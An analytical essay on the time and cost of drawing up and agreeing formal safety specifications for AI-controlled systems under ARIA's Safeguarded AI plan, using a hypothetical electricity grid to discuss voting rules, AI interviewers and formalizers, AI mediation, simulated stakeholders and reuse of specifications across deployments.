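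Some refusals are also sincere and impossible to reconcile. In another example from Choo and colleagues, each of two parties needs its own preferred option at least 60 per cent of the time. Asking more questions or doing more computing won't produce an agreement. The software can still identify a small group whose demands conflict, and this group never has to be larger than the number of policies. With four policies and 200 stakeholders, at most four parties would have to meet. Choo and colleagues recommend changing the options at that point, for example by adding safety measures. On the grid, the parties might decide to pay for batteries in the district that would lose power most often. Narrowing the dispute this way could save a lot of time, but people would still have to think of the batteries and agree who pays for them.

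### How large a majority?

The OAA avoids some hold-outs because its final vote needs only a weighted majority. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Raising the required majority increases the time and effort needed to reach agreement, because more people must be persuaded and each has more power to hold out. It also reduces the harm that the winners can impose on everyone else. The best threshold minimises the sum of this harm and the effort of reaching agreement.

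Raising the voting threshold on the grid from 51 to 75 per cent is worthwhile if it adds £200,000 to the cost of talks but spares the outvoted customers £600,000 in expected losses. Going on to 100 per cent might add another £2 million as hold-outs appear and prevent only £300,000 in losses, so the stakeholders should stop at 75. The best threshold depends on these figures. A vote on who loses power in winter probably deserves a higher threshold than a vote on how the operator publishes its prices, because the losers could suffer far more.

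On this analysis, a bargaining solver is a reason to require larger majorities. If software makes it easier to find a compromise that suits 75 per cent of stakeholders instead of 51, protecting the additional 24 per cent takes less effort. The argument is weaker when hold-outs or secrecy cause most of the difficulty, because the solver only helps with the search for a compromise.

Nash's formula also protects the outvoted to some extent, because it never leaves anyone below their disagreement point. If the parties give honest inputs, a majority has little reason to reject the result except the hope of a better one. That hope could be a problem when the solver is easy to rerun. For example, a coalition with 51 per cent of the votes could keep rejecting compromises until the others agreed to change the weights.

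The OAA also lets a weighted majority switch to a different voting rule, which is a weaker point of the plan. Buchanan and Tullock thought people could agree almost unanimously on a rule if they set it early, because nobody would know which votes they would lose. Stakeholders on a grid already know, since the hospital will always want priority and a poor district can guess that it will be disconnected often. A majority that knows its interests can choose a rule that suits it and keep using it.

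### ARIA's project on safety preferences

Dalrymple's programme funds a project on these questions called Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems (ASPAI), which Markus Brill leads. The team is developing ways to combine people's views on acceptable risk into specifications for a gatekeeper. It includes Paul Goldberg, one of the researchers who counted the yes/no questions.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), which ASPAI funded, studies which options a group should allow, given what its members find acceptable. One of its examples, deciding what an autonomous energy grid may do without human approval, is close to the grid case. The paper's rules produce a list of permitted options rather than a single winner, and somebody chooses from the list later.

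A simple majority threshold permits every option that at least half of the people approve. It gives a minority no protection, however badly an option would hurt them. Under the disapproval veto core, a minority can block a share of the options equal to its share of the people, provided its members all disapprove of those options and rank them near the bottom. For example, if 25 of 100 stakeholders disapprove of the same two of ten grid policies and rank them last, they can block both.

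That rule can let through options that hardly anyone likes if no group is united enough to block them. Dong and colleagues therefore propose an approval-weighted version, in which a group's power to block an option depends on how many people approve of it. Against an option that everyone else approves, a group of s people out of n can block s/(n − s) of the options.

| Share of people who object | Simple majority | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted version |
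| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | none | 10% | 11% |
| 25% | none | 25% | 33% |
| 40% | none | 40% | 67% |

The percentages are approximate when there are only a few options. Small groups have almost the same power under both veto rules. But under the approval-weighted version, a group close to half can block nearly everything, and options without majority support never pass.

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. One was a survey of how 301 people would prioritise patients for kidney transplants. In 37 of the 60 cases built from it, the majority threshold permitted an option that a minority could have blocked under the disapproval veto core. The disapproval veto core permitted options without majority support in all 60 cases. The approval-weighted version avoided both failures on every dataset and permitted roughly as many options as the majority threshold. This is encouraging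 for the OAA because it suggests that protecting minorities needn't leave far fewer options.

But the people in these datasets had little reason to bluff, because they were answering surveys or judging hypothetical cases, some of which were computer-generated. Dong and colleagues assume that everyone answers truthfully and leave strategic behaviour to future work.

The results of the veto rules also depend on who writes the list of options. If somebody adds ten absurd policies to the ten for the grid, the 25 stakeholders can still block only about a quarter of the list under the disapproval veto core, or a third under the approval-weighted version. The absurd policies fill the bottom half of their ranking, so the stakeholders can no longer block the two original policies that would have hurt them. Somebody would have to keep such policies off the list, and the parties would have to trust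 whoever did it.

Stakeholders also have a reason to approve as few policies as possible. Under the approval-weighted version, people who approve a policy can't join others in blocking it, and each approval makes the policy harder for others to block. If the factories, the hospitals and the households each had a third of the votes and approved only their own favourite, no policy would reach a majority and the list would be empty.

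## How much of the work can AI systems take over?

A bargaining solver needs preferences that somebody has already collected and turned into formulas. Dalrymple expected AI systems to do much of this work, and language models can now attempt most of it. They can interview people, write formal specifications, draft compromises and imitate the answers absent people would give. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities one at a time, on students, paid volunteers and programming exercises. Nobody seems to have combined them to settle a specification between parties with conflicting interests.

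### Interviewing

Li, Tamkin and colleagues set out the basic method in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). They had a language model ask users questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers, instead of having users write instructions or label examples. They tried this on article recommendations, moral judgements and rules for valid email addresses. The model often learned more about what users wanted than it did from their written instructions. Users also found answering less tiring, and said the questions raised points they hadn't thought of. That is promising for the OAA, because hidden requirements are the most common complaint in surveys of software projects.

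In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) tested a chatbot on full requirements interviews. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, either a three-sentence prompt or a long one with interview guidelines. In 33 interviews, participants, mostly computer science students, played the owner of a hair salon or the manager of a ski resort. Reviewers found about as many mistakes in the chatbot's interviews as in 18 earlier interviews conducted by students with some training. With the short prompt, the chatbot fully drew out 61 per cent of the requirements on the researchers' list and partly drew out another 13 per cent.

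The 74 per cent figure is hard to judge because the comparison with human interviewers covered only mistakes. The task was also easier than a real interview, since the participants had just read a description of the business and had no habits or unwritten rules for the chatbot to uncover. On the other hand, every requirement came up in at least one of the interviews with the short prompt, so a chatbot that misses something in one conversation may catch it in the next. This works for needs that many people share, but if only one family on the grid depends on a ventilator at home, the chatbot can find out only from that family's interview.

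*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI system or a trained but non-expert human. The interviews took about as long in both groups, but the AI system asked more than twice as many questions and got roughly 65 per cent more text from each student. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the software, reports no significant difference in how specific or relevant the answers were. It attributes the gap between the groups to the time humans need to compose a question, so the gap would probably be smaller in a spoken interview.

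Only the students who talked to the AI system skipped questions. A skipped question about which district should lose power first may matter more than 20 full answers about billing, and a human analyst is more likely to notice the omission and ask again. *AInterviewer* also warns that the result doesn't show that software can replace expert interviewers. That's fair, although the review by Davis, Dieste and colleagues found that an analyst's experience made no clear difference to elicitation.

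AI interviewers may save more calendar time than effort. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes spoken interviews that people start from a link, without an appointment. A hospital manager who has no free afternoon for three weeks could answer at ten in the evening, and all the other interviewees could answer in the same week. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) covers five AI interviewers and 450 participants across 15 studies. Each interview lasted up to 30 minutes, so the participants still spent up to 225 hours answering. Some delays would remain for the grid deployment, because the regulator's staff need their lawyers' permission to talk to an AI system, just as they do to talk to a person.

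### Writing the formulas

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, explains why even short requests are hard to translate into formal specifications. If a user asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of the 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop both and return 1, 3, 4. A formal specification has to pick one, and only the user knows which is right. Lahiri therefore considers checking specifications, rather than writing them, the main bottleneck.

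Recent accuracy figures vary widely with the task. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written requirement and a C program that might or might not meet it. A faithful specification should expose a faulty program. GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that passed the researchers' test of faithfulness for 26 per cent of 903 faulty programs, and two other models did so for 24 to 25 per cent. The true figures may be higher, because the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning. They also couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications and counted them as failures.

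In 33 cases, GPT-5.5's specification let a faulty program pass. In 27 of them, GPT-5.5 had copied the program's error into the specification, rather than just writing one too weak to catch it. An AI system could make a similar mistake on the grid if it wrote clauses after studying how dispatchers work today. If dispatchers have always disconnected the same poor district first, the system might make that habit a requirement, even though nobody asked for it.

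Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, got much better results with 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned all of them into a consistent formal model on the first attempt. Software then translated the formulas into English and back, and all 64 kept their meaning. A misreading can also go undetected in this check, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. But when the researchers deliberately changed single requirements, for instance by altering a limit, comparison with the model exposed 249 of the 256 changes.

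The dialysis requirements were already precise. A typical one requires an alarm if the machine has infused more than 400 millilitres during a bolus, a single large dose of fluid. Hall and Eiers also gave the model a list of 85 variables to write formulas with. A hospital manager who asks not to lose power "for long" gives neither a number nor a variable. An AI system can probably translate the manager's request well once people have made the five or so decisions the request leaves open, but making those decisions is most of the work.

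Models can also misread requirements about timing. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems and found that models picked out the basic facts well but often combined them wrongly. In one case, GPT-4o treated "unless" as "not", when the engineers meant "until this happens". GPT-4o is an old model, but a grid specification would contain many such words.

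### Checking the translation

Since stakeholders are poor at reading formulas, an AI system could read the formulas for them. Asking a model whether a formula matches the stakeholder's request works less well than one might hope, because seeing the request biases the model's reading of the formula. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the job in two. One model translates the formula into English without seeing the request, and a second model compares the translation with the request.

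The test covered 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements. For program specifications in the language Dafny, claimcheck accepted 92 per cent of the faithful ones and caught 95 per cent of the faulty ones. It did a little worse on mathematical statements. Given 90 sound clauses and 10 flawed ones, and the same error rates as in Dafny, it would miss about half a flaw on average and wrongly dispute seven or eight sound clauses. Three reviewers with the error rate from the robot game would dispute about 65. The comparison is rough because the faulty pairs are altered versions of correct ones, for instance with a number changed, and real mistakes may be harder to spot.

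Even a perfect version of this check only shows that the formula matches the wording. If the hospital manager's request allows repeated 29-minute outages, claimcheck should confirm a formula that allows them too.

An AI system also cannot settle what a specification should say by generating many versions and choosing the most common one. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple programming task for which a model wrote 30 specifications. The most common version appeared eight times and was wrong, while the correct one appeared five times. The paper's method has the model write each specification in two artificial languages with different structures, and accepts it only if software proves that both versions mean the same thing. Compared with the best alternative, this raised the share of accepted specifications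 that were correct by 12 per cent on one set of tasks and 43 per cent on another. The method needs no human help, but it can only check a specification against the text of the request.

A better approach is to have people judge well-chosen examples. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped to develop, generates several candidate programs from a request and finds an input for which their outputs differ. The user then judges whether the output shown for that input is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder and 40 per cent without it. They also found the work less mentally demanding with the tool.

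This result seems to conflict with the robot experiments, in which drawing example routes barely improved people's judgement. The difference is probably that people in those experiments chose their own examples, whereas TiCoder looks for cases where plausible readings differ. It might show the hospital manager one evening with a single 25-minute outage and another with ten of the same length, and let the manager mark which evenings are acceptable.

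Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) use similar questions as the last step of a tool called Monty, described in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*. They tested it on 541 short requirements for Java programs. With a fairly small language model, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 75 to 92 per cent on one dataset and from 64 to 85 per cent on another. But the "user" in these tests was a program that already had the right answer. A tenants' association may need a meeting to answer one question, and its members may disagree.

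These tools also miss anything that every candidate formula leaves out, because they generate questions only about cases where the candidates differ. If no candidate accounts for patients on ventilators at home, for example, the tools won't generate a question about them. Dalrymple's elicitors are meant to fill this gap, but they would need a good model of what people hate, which is harder to test than a Java program.

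### Finding common ground

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Participants first write their opinions on a question. One language model drafts statements for the group, and another predicts how strongly each participant would endorse each draft. Participants then criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it.

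According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), participants preferred the AI statements to those of human mediators just over 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over an even split. The researchers had given the mediator role to ordinary participants, not professionals. The result suggests that software can draft statements at least as well as an amateur mediator. It doesn't show that software could have handled the Grand Canyon talks, where the parties had lawyers and $2 billion at stake.

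Volpe, one of the critics whom *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* discusses, argues that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom the system is named, never made consensus the goal of deliberation. If so, he might not have approved of the system. In practice, a system that searches for statements people will endorse may also find vague ones, because almost everybody can endorse avoiding "disproportionate harm" to any district. A formal specification needs a number for how much harm is disproportionate.

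The system's developers make a more limited claim in a follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). They describe common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. On this account, a mediator could narrow a dispute before people vote or negotiate. In an OAA deployment, it could help representatives agree on which clauses are in dispute, and leave the numbers to the bargaining solver.

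Using AI to mediate saves fairly little effort, though. As *Habermolt* (2026) points out, an AI mediator speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. If 12 representatives and a mediator meet for 20 hours, the mediator accounts for only 20 of the 260 person-hours. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which recommends human oversight, the Habermas Machine also assumes that participants already know the subject. In hydropower licensing, people argued most about the studies, and an AI mediator that supplies no information can't settle factual disputes like these.

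### Standing in for people

*Habermolt* explores a more radical way to reduce the work, in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. In principle, 10,000 simulated households could consider a grid policy overnight. Whether this could work depends on how accurate the simulations are and whether their agreements bind anyone.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI system to interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then simulated them from the transcripts. The simulations matched people's answers to a long-running social survey about 69 per cent of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own answers about 81 per cent of the time. The often-quoted 85 per cent accuracy is the first figure divided by the second.

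A specification often depends on people with unusual views. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues found that ChatGPT could reproduce average opinions quite well, but its simulated answers varied less than real ones and changed with the wording of the prompt. A simulation of stakeholders with too little variety will tend to miss the family that would veto a policy everyone else accepts. The problem is worse when everyone must agree. If a simulation predicts each of ten parties correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

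In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), language models negotiated the prices of consumer goods on behalf of buyers and sellers. Users of stronger models tended to get better deals, and some models exceeded their budget or accepted unreasonable prices. A factory that can afford the best model might therefore gain at the expense of a tenants' association with a cheaper one, even if both are honest about what they want.

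More accurate simulations wouldn't answer the objection about consent, because predicting that a family would accept a small risk of a blackout is different from the family accepting it. The family may not know the talks are happening, in which case it can't walk out of them. People could authorise an AI representative, as they authorise a lawyer, but they would then have to instruct it and check what it agreed to, which would use up some of the time saved.

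Simulations are still useful for preparation. They can help identify groups that might object, so that someone can ask those groups directly. They could also supply the first guess at a compromise in Choo and colleagues' questioning method, where a bad guess adds questions but doesn't commit anyone to that compromise.

### Public input on AI models

AI companies have run a few exercises that resemble parts of the OAA process, because they collected the public's wishes and used them to change a system's rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. In this experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on short statements and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per person.

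The researchers turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles in English that Anthropic used to train a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own list. The model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's list, and it showed less social bias. The model was experimental, but Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

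OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise, which compared the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Participants didn't read the Model Spec. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. An AI system then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and on average participants agreed with its ranking about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. Some of the agreement may arise because OpenAI had already trained the AI system on data about human preferences.

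OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed rules. In one, software found patterns in the rankings, drafted new wording and tested whether it improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals. The researcher noticed things the software missed, for example that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, having a researcher read the responses doesn't scale to a much larger group. After an internal review, the company adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. A summary by the website LLMBase (2025) mentions changes to the guidelines on political content.

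The account gives no cost or total duration. OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people in February 2025 and published the results above in August. If both involved the same people, the process took at least six months, even with AI help and no negotiation between participants.

OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, which is the most important step for the OAA. It acknowledges this, and that people judged each answer in isolation instead of weighing one principle against another. OpenAI employees made the final decisions, which is normal for a company's own product, but a hospital and a factory wouldn't accept a grid operator's employees doing the same.

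Both exercises produced English text, which leaves room for interpretation. ARIA also funds a project on deliberative safety specifications, whose team is designing public deliberations meant to produce formal specifications. This would be much closer to the OAA, but the team doesn't seem to have published the number of participants, the cost or any results yet.

### How an elicitor can shape the answers

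A person who isn't sure what they want is open to suggestion. In one of Korn and colleagues' interviews, the chatbot asked how a customer would make a booking. The participant wasn't sure and asked for help, so the chatbot supplied a complete scenario, starting from the home page. The researchers noticed that such suggestions sometimes steered the conversation. The chatbot introduced new ideas in 15 per cent of its questions with the short prompt and 10 per cent with the long one.

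Suggestions can help people notice needs they would otherwise have forgotten. But the record doesn't distinguish between needs a person had and needs they merely went along with. Suggestions can also influence people's opinions after the conversation ends. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

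Translation can have the same effect without a conversation. Hall and Eiers found ambiguous requirements by having the model translate each one five times and comparing the results. Twelve of the 64 requirements were translated in more than one way. One gave a temperature range of 33 to 40°C without making clear whether exactly 33°C was allowed. The model then rewrote the 12 requirements until its translations agreed, before passing them to the user for review. It matters little who decides whether exactly 33°C is allowed, but if software rewrote "for long" as "for more than 30 minutes" and a busy manager approved it, the software would have made a decision that belongs to doctors and patients.

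The grid operator would probably choose and pay for the AI elicitor, and the operator has its own interest in the answers. To reduce the risk that the elicitor steers stakeholders towards the operator's preferences, the version-control software in Dalrymple's plan could record whether a person or an AI system first proposed each clause. Organisers could also randomly assign stakeholders to two elicitors that offer different examples. If one group asks for a 30-minute limit and the other for two hours, the examples probably explain part of the difference, and the groups need to talk before anyone writes a formula. Few projects could afford two teams of human analysts, but AI interviews are cheap enough to make such a test practical. The test wouldn't help with people who deliberately misreport their preferences.

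### Which hours fall

The earlier grid examples give a rough idea of how much effort AI could save. They involve 12 two-hour interviews, a week to write them up, 30 requests that each take a specialist an afternoon to formalise, and 150 decisions that each take six representatives an hour. These figures are assumptions, and they leave out the world-model and the bargaining.

| Task | Specialists' hours | Stakeholders' hours |
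| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews | 24 | 24 |
| Writing up | 40 | – |
| Drafting formulas | 120 | – |
| Decisions | – | 900 |
| Total | 184 | 924 |

AI systems can already transcribe interviews, write summaries, draft formulas and search for counterexamples, all of which are counted as specialists' work. But even if they did all of the specialists' work, the total would fall by only about 17 per cent. In practice the saving would be smaller, because somebody has to check the output.

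Cutting the time per decision would help far more. If well-chosen examples let the representatives settle each question in half an hour, that would save 450 hours, more than twice the specialists' total. TiCoder is the best evidence that examples make judgement easier, but its users were individual programmers working on problems that had a right answer. Nobody seems to have measured whether examples help a group with opposed interests decide faster. Examples might even slow the group down by revealing conflicts that vague wording had hidden.

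People need some of the remaining time to reflect. OpenAI concluded from its exercise that better elicitation would require more context and more time for people to deliberate, which would lengthen the process. People also need time to consult others in their organisations. Even in Korn and colleagues' role play, a student playing the resort's manager told the chatbot that he would have to check with his team. A real hospital manager would have to ask the doctors, the engineers and the finance department before accepting a limit on outages.

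Finally, somebody with authority has to approve the specification, and faster drafting with AI won't make a hospital board meet more often. It could even add to the board's work, because revisions would take almost no effort to produce and the board would have to review every revised clause.

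## Can one agreed specification serve many deployments?

Stakeholders could save many of the hours they spend on decisions by agreeing on a specification once and using it in many deployments. ARIA's documents are compatible with a plan to do this with one specification for each domain, such as electricity.

Suppose the shared agreement costs F, and adapting it to one site costs c. If n deployments share the agreement, each of them bears:

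F/n + c

Assuming a fixed cost F of £5 million, shared equally across deployments, and a further cost c of £0.2 million for each deployment, a single deployment would cost £5.2 million, while each of fifty would cost £0.3 million.

| Deployments | Cost of each if c = £0.2m | Cost of each if c = £2m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £5.2m | £7.0m |
| 5 | £1.2m | £3.0m |
| 14 | £0.56m | £2.36m |
| 50 | £0.3m | £2.1m |

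Great Britain has 14 regional electricity distribution areas, so fifty regional grid controllers would have to span several countries with different laws. But the local cost matters more than the number of sites. If the local cost, c, is £2 million per site, each of fifty sites sharing a specification would still pay £2.1 million.

Each site needs its own world-model, because a proof about Manchester's power lines doesn't apply to Cornwall's. Engineers then have to fill in local numbers and repeat the proof, and local people may want to check the result. In her thesis for ARIA, Ammann lists the related problem that someone who didn't produce a proof needs good reason to believe it concerns the system in front of them.

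### When sharing pays

If each site could instead write its own specification from scratch at a cost of S, sharing would be cheaper once n exceeds F/(S − c). With S = £1.5 million and the other figures as before, sharing is cheaper from the fourth deployment. If each site must still spend half of the £1.5 million on local work, sharing is cheaper from the seventh. If adapting the shared specification costs as much as writing a new one, sharing is never cheaper.

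Software companies do the same calculation when they build a product line, which is a family of related products made from common components. *Inferring Information from Feature Diagrams to Product Line Economic Models* (2009) sets out a standard formula. The company pays once to reorganise its work and build the common components, and these costs correspond to F. For each product, it then pays to develop the unique parts and adapt the common ones, and these costs correspond to c.

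Engineers often say that a product line breaks even at about the third product. *A Family of Software Product Lines in Educational Technologies* (2018) applies the break-even formula to teaching software, for which a stand-alone product takes six person-months. If the common components took 12 person-months and each adaptation took two, each product would save four person-months and the product line would break even at the third product (12 ÷ 4). The rule therefore depends on adaptation taking little work.

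Adaptation doesn't always take little work. *Product Line Metrics for Legacy Software in Practice* (2014) compared three products and found that nearly half of their components belonged to only one product. On average, about a quarter of a product's components were common to all three. The comparison counted only identical components, so modifying some of the others could have increased the overlap. A programmer can often modify a component without asking customers, but stakeholders would have to approve any modification to a safety clause.

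Grid operators could estimate how much their specifications overlap before spending £5 million. *Inferring Information from Feature Diagrams* measures a requirement's commonality based on how many products include it. Three regions could each draft their clauses separately and count how many appear in all three. They should count clauses with the same wording but different limits as different, because people would still have to negotiate the limits.

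### Specification patterns

Formal specifications tend to use the same few structures. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, in areas such as avionics, databases and communication protocols. They compared these with a small catalogue of patterns, which are formula templates that an engineer completes by filling in the events.

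Of the 555 specifications, 511 (92 per cent) matched a pattern. Three simple patterns covered about 80 per cent: something never happens, something always holds, or one event always follows another. The hospital clause in the grid example fits the first pattern because a long outage should never happen, but the clause also needs a probability.

The 92 per cent match rate is probably a little high. Dwyer and colleagues, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the specifications. All 139 that this group wrote after the catalogue existed matched a pattern, perhaps because the writers had it in mind. Without those 139, the rate is 89 per cent. The three most common patterns overall were the three most common among the 251 specifications from other people, so the main result seems sound.

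Later catalogues for robots had similar results. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) reports that its catalogue could express 370 of 436 mission requirements, or 85 per cent. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (Etumi, Taylor and Farrell, 2025) tried existing robot patterns on 116 requirements for spacecraft and other space systems. Many fitted, but the team had to add five patterns, for example for staying inside a boundary and for reconnecting after a lost signal. A catalogue from one industry can therefore be a good starting point for another, even if it doesn't cover every requirement.

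Patterns save less work than these percentages suggest, because they supply the form of a requirement but not its content. One of the space requirements is that small satellites stay inside a two-metre cube on the International Space Station. The pattern supplies "stay inside this region", but somebody still has to choose the region's size. Etumi and colleagues often had to infer a requirement's timing from the mission description because the English sentence left it out.

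Even a perfect catalogue would save only the 120 hours of drafting in the earlier grid estimate, not the 900 hours of decisions. Probabilities were also uncommon in the space requirements, while an OAA specification would need a probability in most clauses, often with a comparison to what would have happened without the AI. Dwyer and colleagues believed patterns help people write specifications faster, but had only anecdotal evidence for this.

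### Rules that already cover many cases

Governments often make one decision that covers many projects. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, agencies avoid most full reviews, which take years, through categorical exclusions. An agency exempts a whole class of actions that normally do little environmental harm. The Department of Energy, for instance, has long exempted solar panels on existing buildings. Its staff still check each case for extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to a protected site. Since 2023, an agency has also been able to adopt another agency's exclusion after consulting it and notifying the public.

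Exclusions show that the local cost can be very low when the stakes are low. An update to a grid controller's demand forecasts might qualify for a similar exclusion, but a controller that decides who loses power wouldn't, because the harm from an outage depends on who lives in the district.

For more serious projects, agencies can do a programmatic review, which studies a whole programme or region once so that later reviews only have to cover what is specific to a site. The Bureau of Land Management did this for solar power on public land in six western states. The review took nearly four and a half years, from May 2008 to October 2012, and set aside 17 zones for development. In 2015, the government approved three solar projects in one of these zones, Dry Lake in Nevada. It said their reviews had taken less than ten months, under half the time projects had needed before.

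This is encouraging evidence for sharing, but the shared review didn't produce all of the saving. The Bureau had chosen the zones partly to avoid conflicts over wildlife and scenery, so projects there would probably have gone faster without it. An OAA specification would have the same advantage if its first users were the sites where people already agreed.

The electricity industry in Great Britain has gone further and written down its shared rules in technical detail. The Grid Code sets out what power stations and networks must do to connect to the transmission system and keep it stable. Panels drawn largely from the industry develop changes to the code, and Ofgem, the energy regulator, decides on the important ones.

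One of the code's rules closely resembles a clause about disconnecting customers. The electricity system normally runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. If it drops to 48.8 hertz, automatic relays start disconnecting customers in stages. The national rule fixes the frequencies and the share of demand to disconnect at each stage, but it leaves the most contentious decision, which circuits to disconnect, to regional network companies.

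On 9 August 2019, two large generators failed within moments of each other, and the first stage of the national disconnection rule cut off about 1.1 million customers, including Newcastle Airport. The rule worked roughly as intended, but the choice of circuits had failed to protect a site that many people would want protected. People who reuse a specification still need to find out which local sites matter.

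Shared rules can also allow for differences between places. Engineering Recommendation P2, a British standard for distribution networks, requires companies to restore supply faster where a fault affects more demand. Customers in a group of up to 1 megawatt may have to wait until engineers repair the fault, but companies must restore most of the demand in a group of between 1 and 12 megawatts within three hours. This avoids negotiating a separate limit for each village, but every small village gets the weaker protection, including one with many elderly residents.

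### Prohibitions and trade-offs

The OAA's preference for prohibitions should make specifications easier to reuse. *Safety First*, a collection of davidad's statements on this idea, quotes him as wanting to specify "the absence of a catastrophe" and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. People in different regions may want different things from a power grid, but almost all of them want hospitals to keep their electricity.

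Prohibitions are also easy to combine. A region that wants extra protection for care homes can add a clause without weakening the national ones, because any policy that obeys the longer list also obeys the shorter one. The national stakeholders don't have to meet again, although software has to search for a new policy and prove it safe. Goals are harder to add. If one region adds "keep bills low" to a list that already includes "cut emissions", somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

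Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's example of how a person who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing, by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Governments have chosen different limits, even though human ears are much the same everywhere. American workplace rules allow an average of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day, while the British limit is 87, taking hearing protection into account. Employers and workers in each country had to settle how much of the same harm to accept.

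The cost of avoiding harm in electricity supply also differs by place. Suppose a national clause cuts the yearly probability of a long outage at each hospital from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A city hospital with several power lines nearby might achieve this for £10,000 a year. An island hospital that depends on one undersea cable might need a second cable at £2 million a year. The city would pay about £1.1 million for each outage avoided, and the island about £222 million. The islanders might well prefer to spend the money on better generators or an air ambulance.

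A long list of prohibitions can also rule out every possible policy. In a severe power shortage, the controller has to disconnect somebody, so no policy can satisfy a list that protects hospitals, factories and every household. The stakeholders then have to rank the harms, and the ranking will depend on local conditions. A power cut in January does more harm in a cold region with electric heating than in a mild one where most homes burn gas.

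In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wanted safety specifications during the programme to focus on harm that might come from within the system itself, which narrows the problem somewhat. For a grid, a clause against unstable switching or overloaded equipment could probably apply in every region, but the rules for sharing power during a shortage would still need local decisions.

### Renewing an agreement

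Deployments can share a specification only while it still fits them. The world-model changes when engineers add equipment, the law changes, or hospitals open or close. In davidad's plan, each change to the world-model requires rebasing the stakeholders' preferences onto the new version.

Most clauses should carry over without a meeting. If the modellers replace the term "outage" with two terms, one for a complete loss of power and one for a drop in voltage, software can find every clause that uses the old term. Clauses that don't use it, such as those about prices or emissions, can stay as they are. But only the hospital can say whether its clause should cover a drop in voltage that shuts down a scanner but leaves the lights on.

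Better tools could reduce this work. Ammann wants software that rechecks only what an edit affects and identifies the constraint that two conflicting edits violate, instead of just showing where the text differs. Kolly and Segerie describe the aim of building models from edits small enough for one expert to fully understand. That would help with auditing, but an engineer who understands an edit still can't decide for residents whether its consequences are acceptable.

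Some changes weaken a clause without creating a conflict that software can detect. The hospital clause compares the controller with "today's dispatchers". After ten years of automated control, most of those dispatchers will have retired, and the comparison will depend on a model of how people used to work. The formula will still be valid and the proof may still succeed, but the clause will offer less and less useful protection. Somebody therefore has to reread old clauses even when nothing seems wrong with them.

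Frequent revision can raise the cost per deployment well above the earlier figure. Suppose fifty deployments share a specification for 15 years and revise it every three years, which makes four revisions. If each revision costs £1 million centrally and £50,000 at each site, the total shared cost rises from £5 million to £9 million and the local cost per site from £0.2 million to £0.4 million. Each deployment then pays £0.58 million instead of £0.3 million. Central revisions account for only £80,000 of that increase, and local ones for £200,000. Requirements in business software change by a few per cent a month during development. If the shared specification's requirements changed at that rate, three years would be a long time between revisions.

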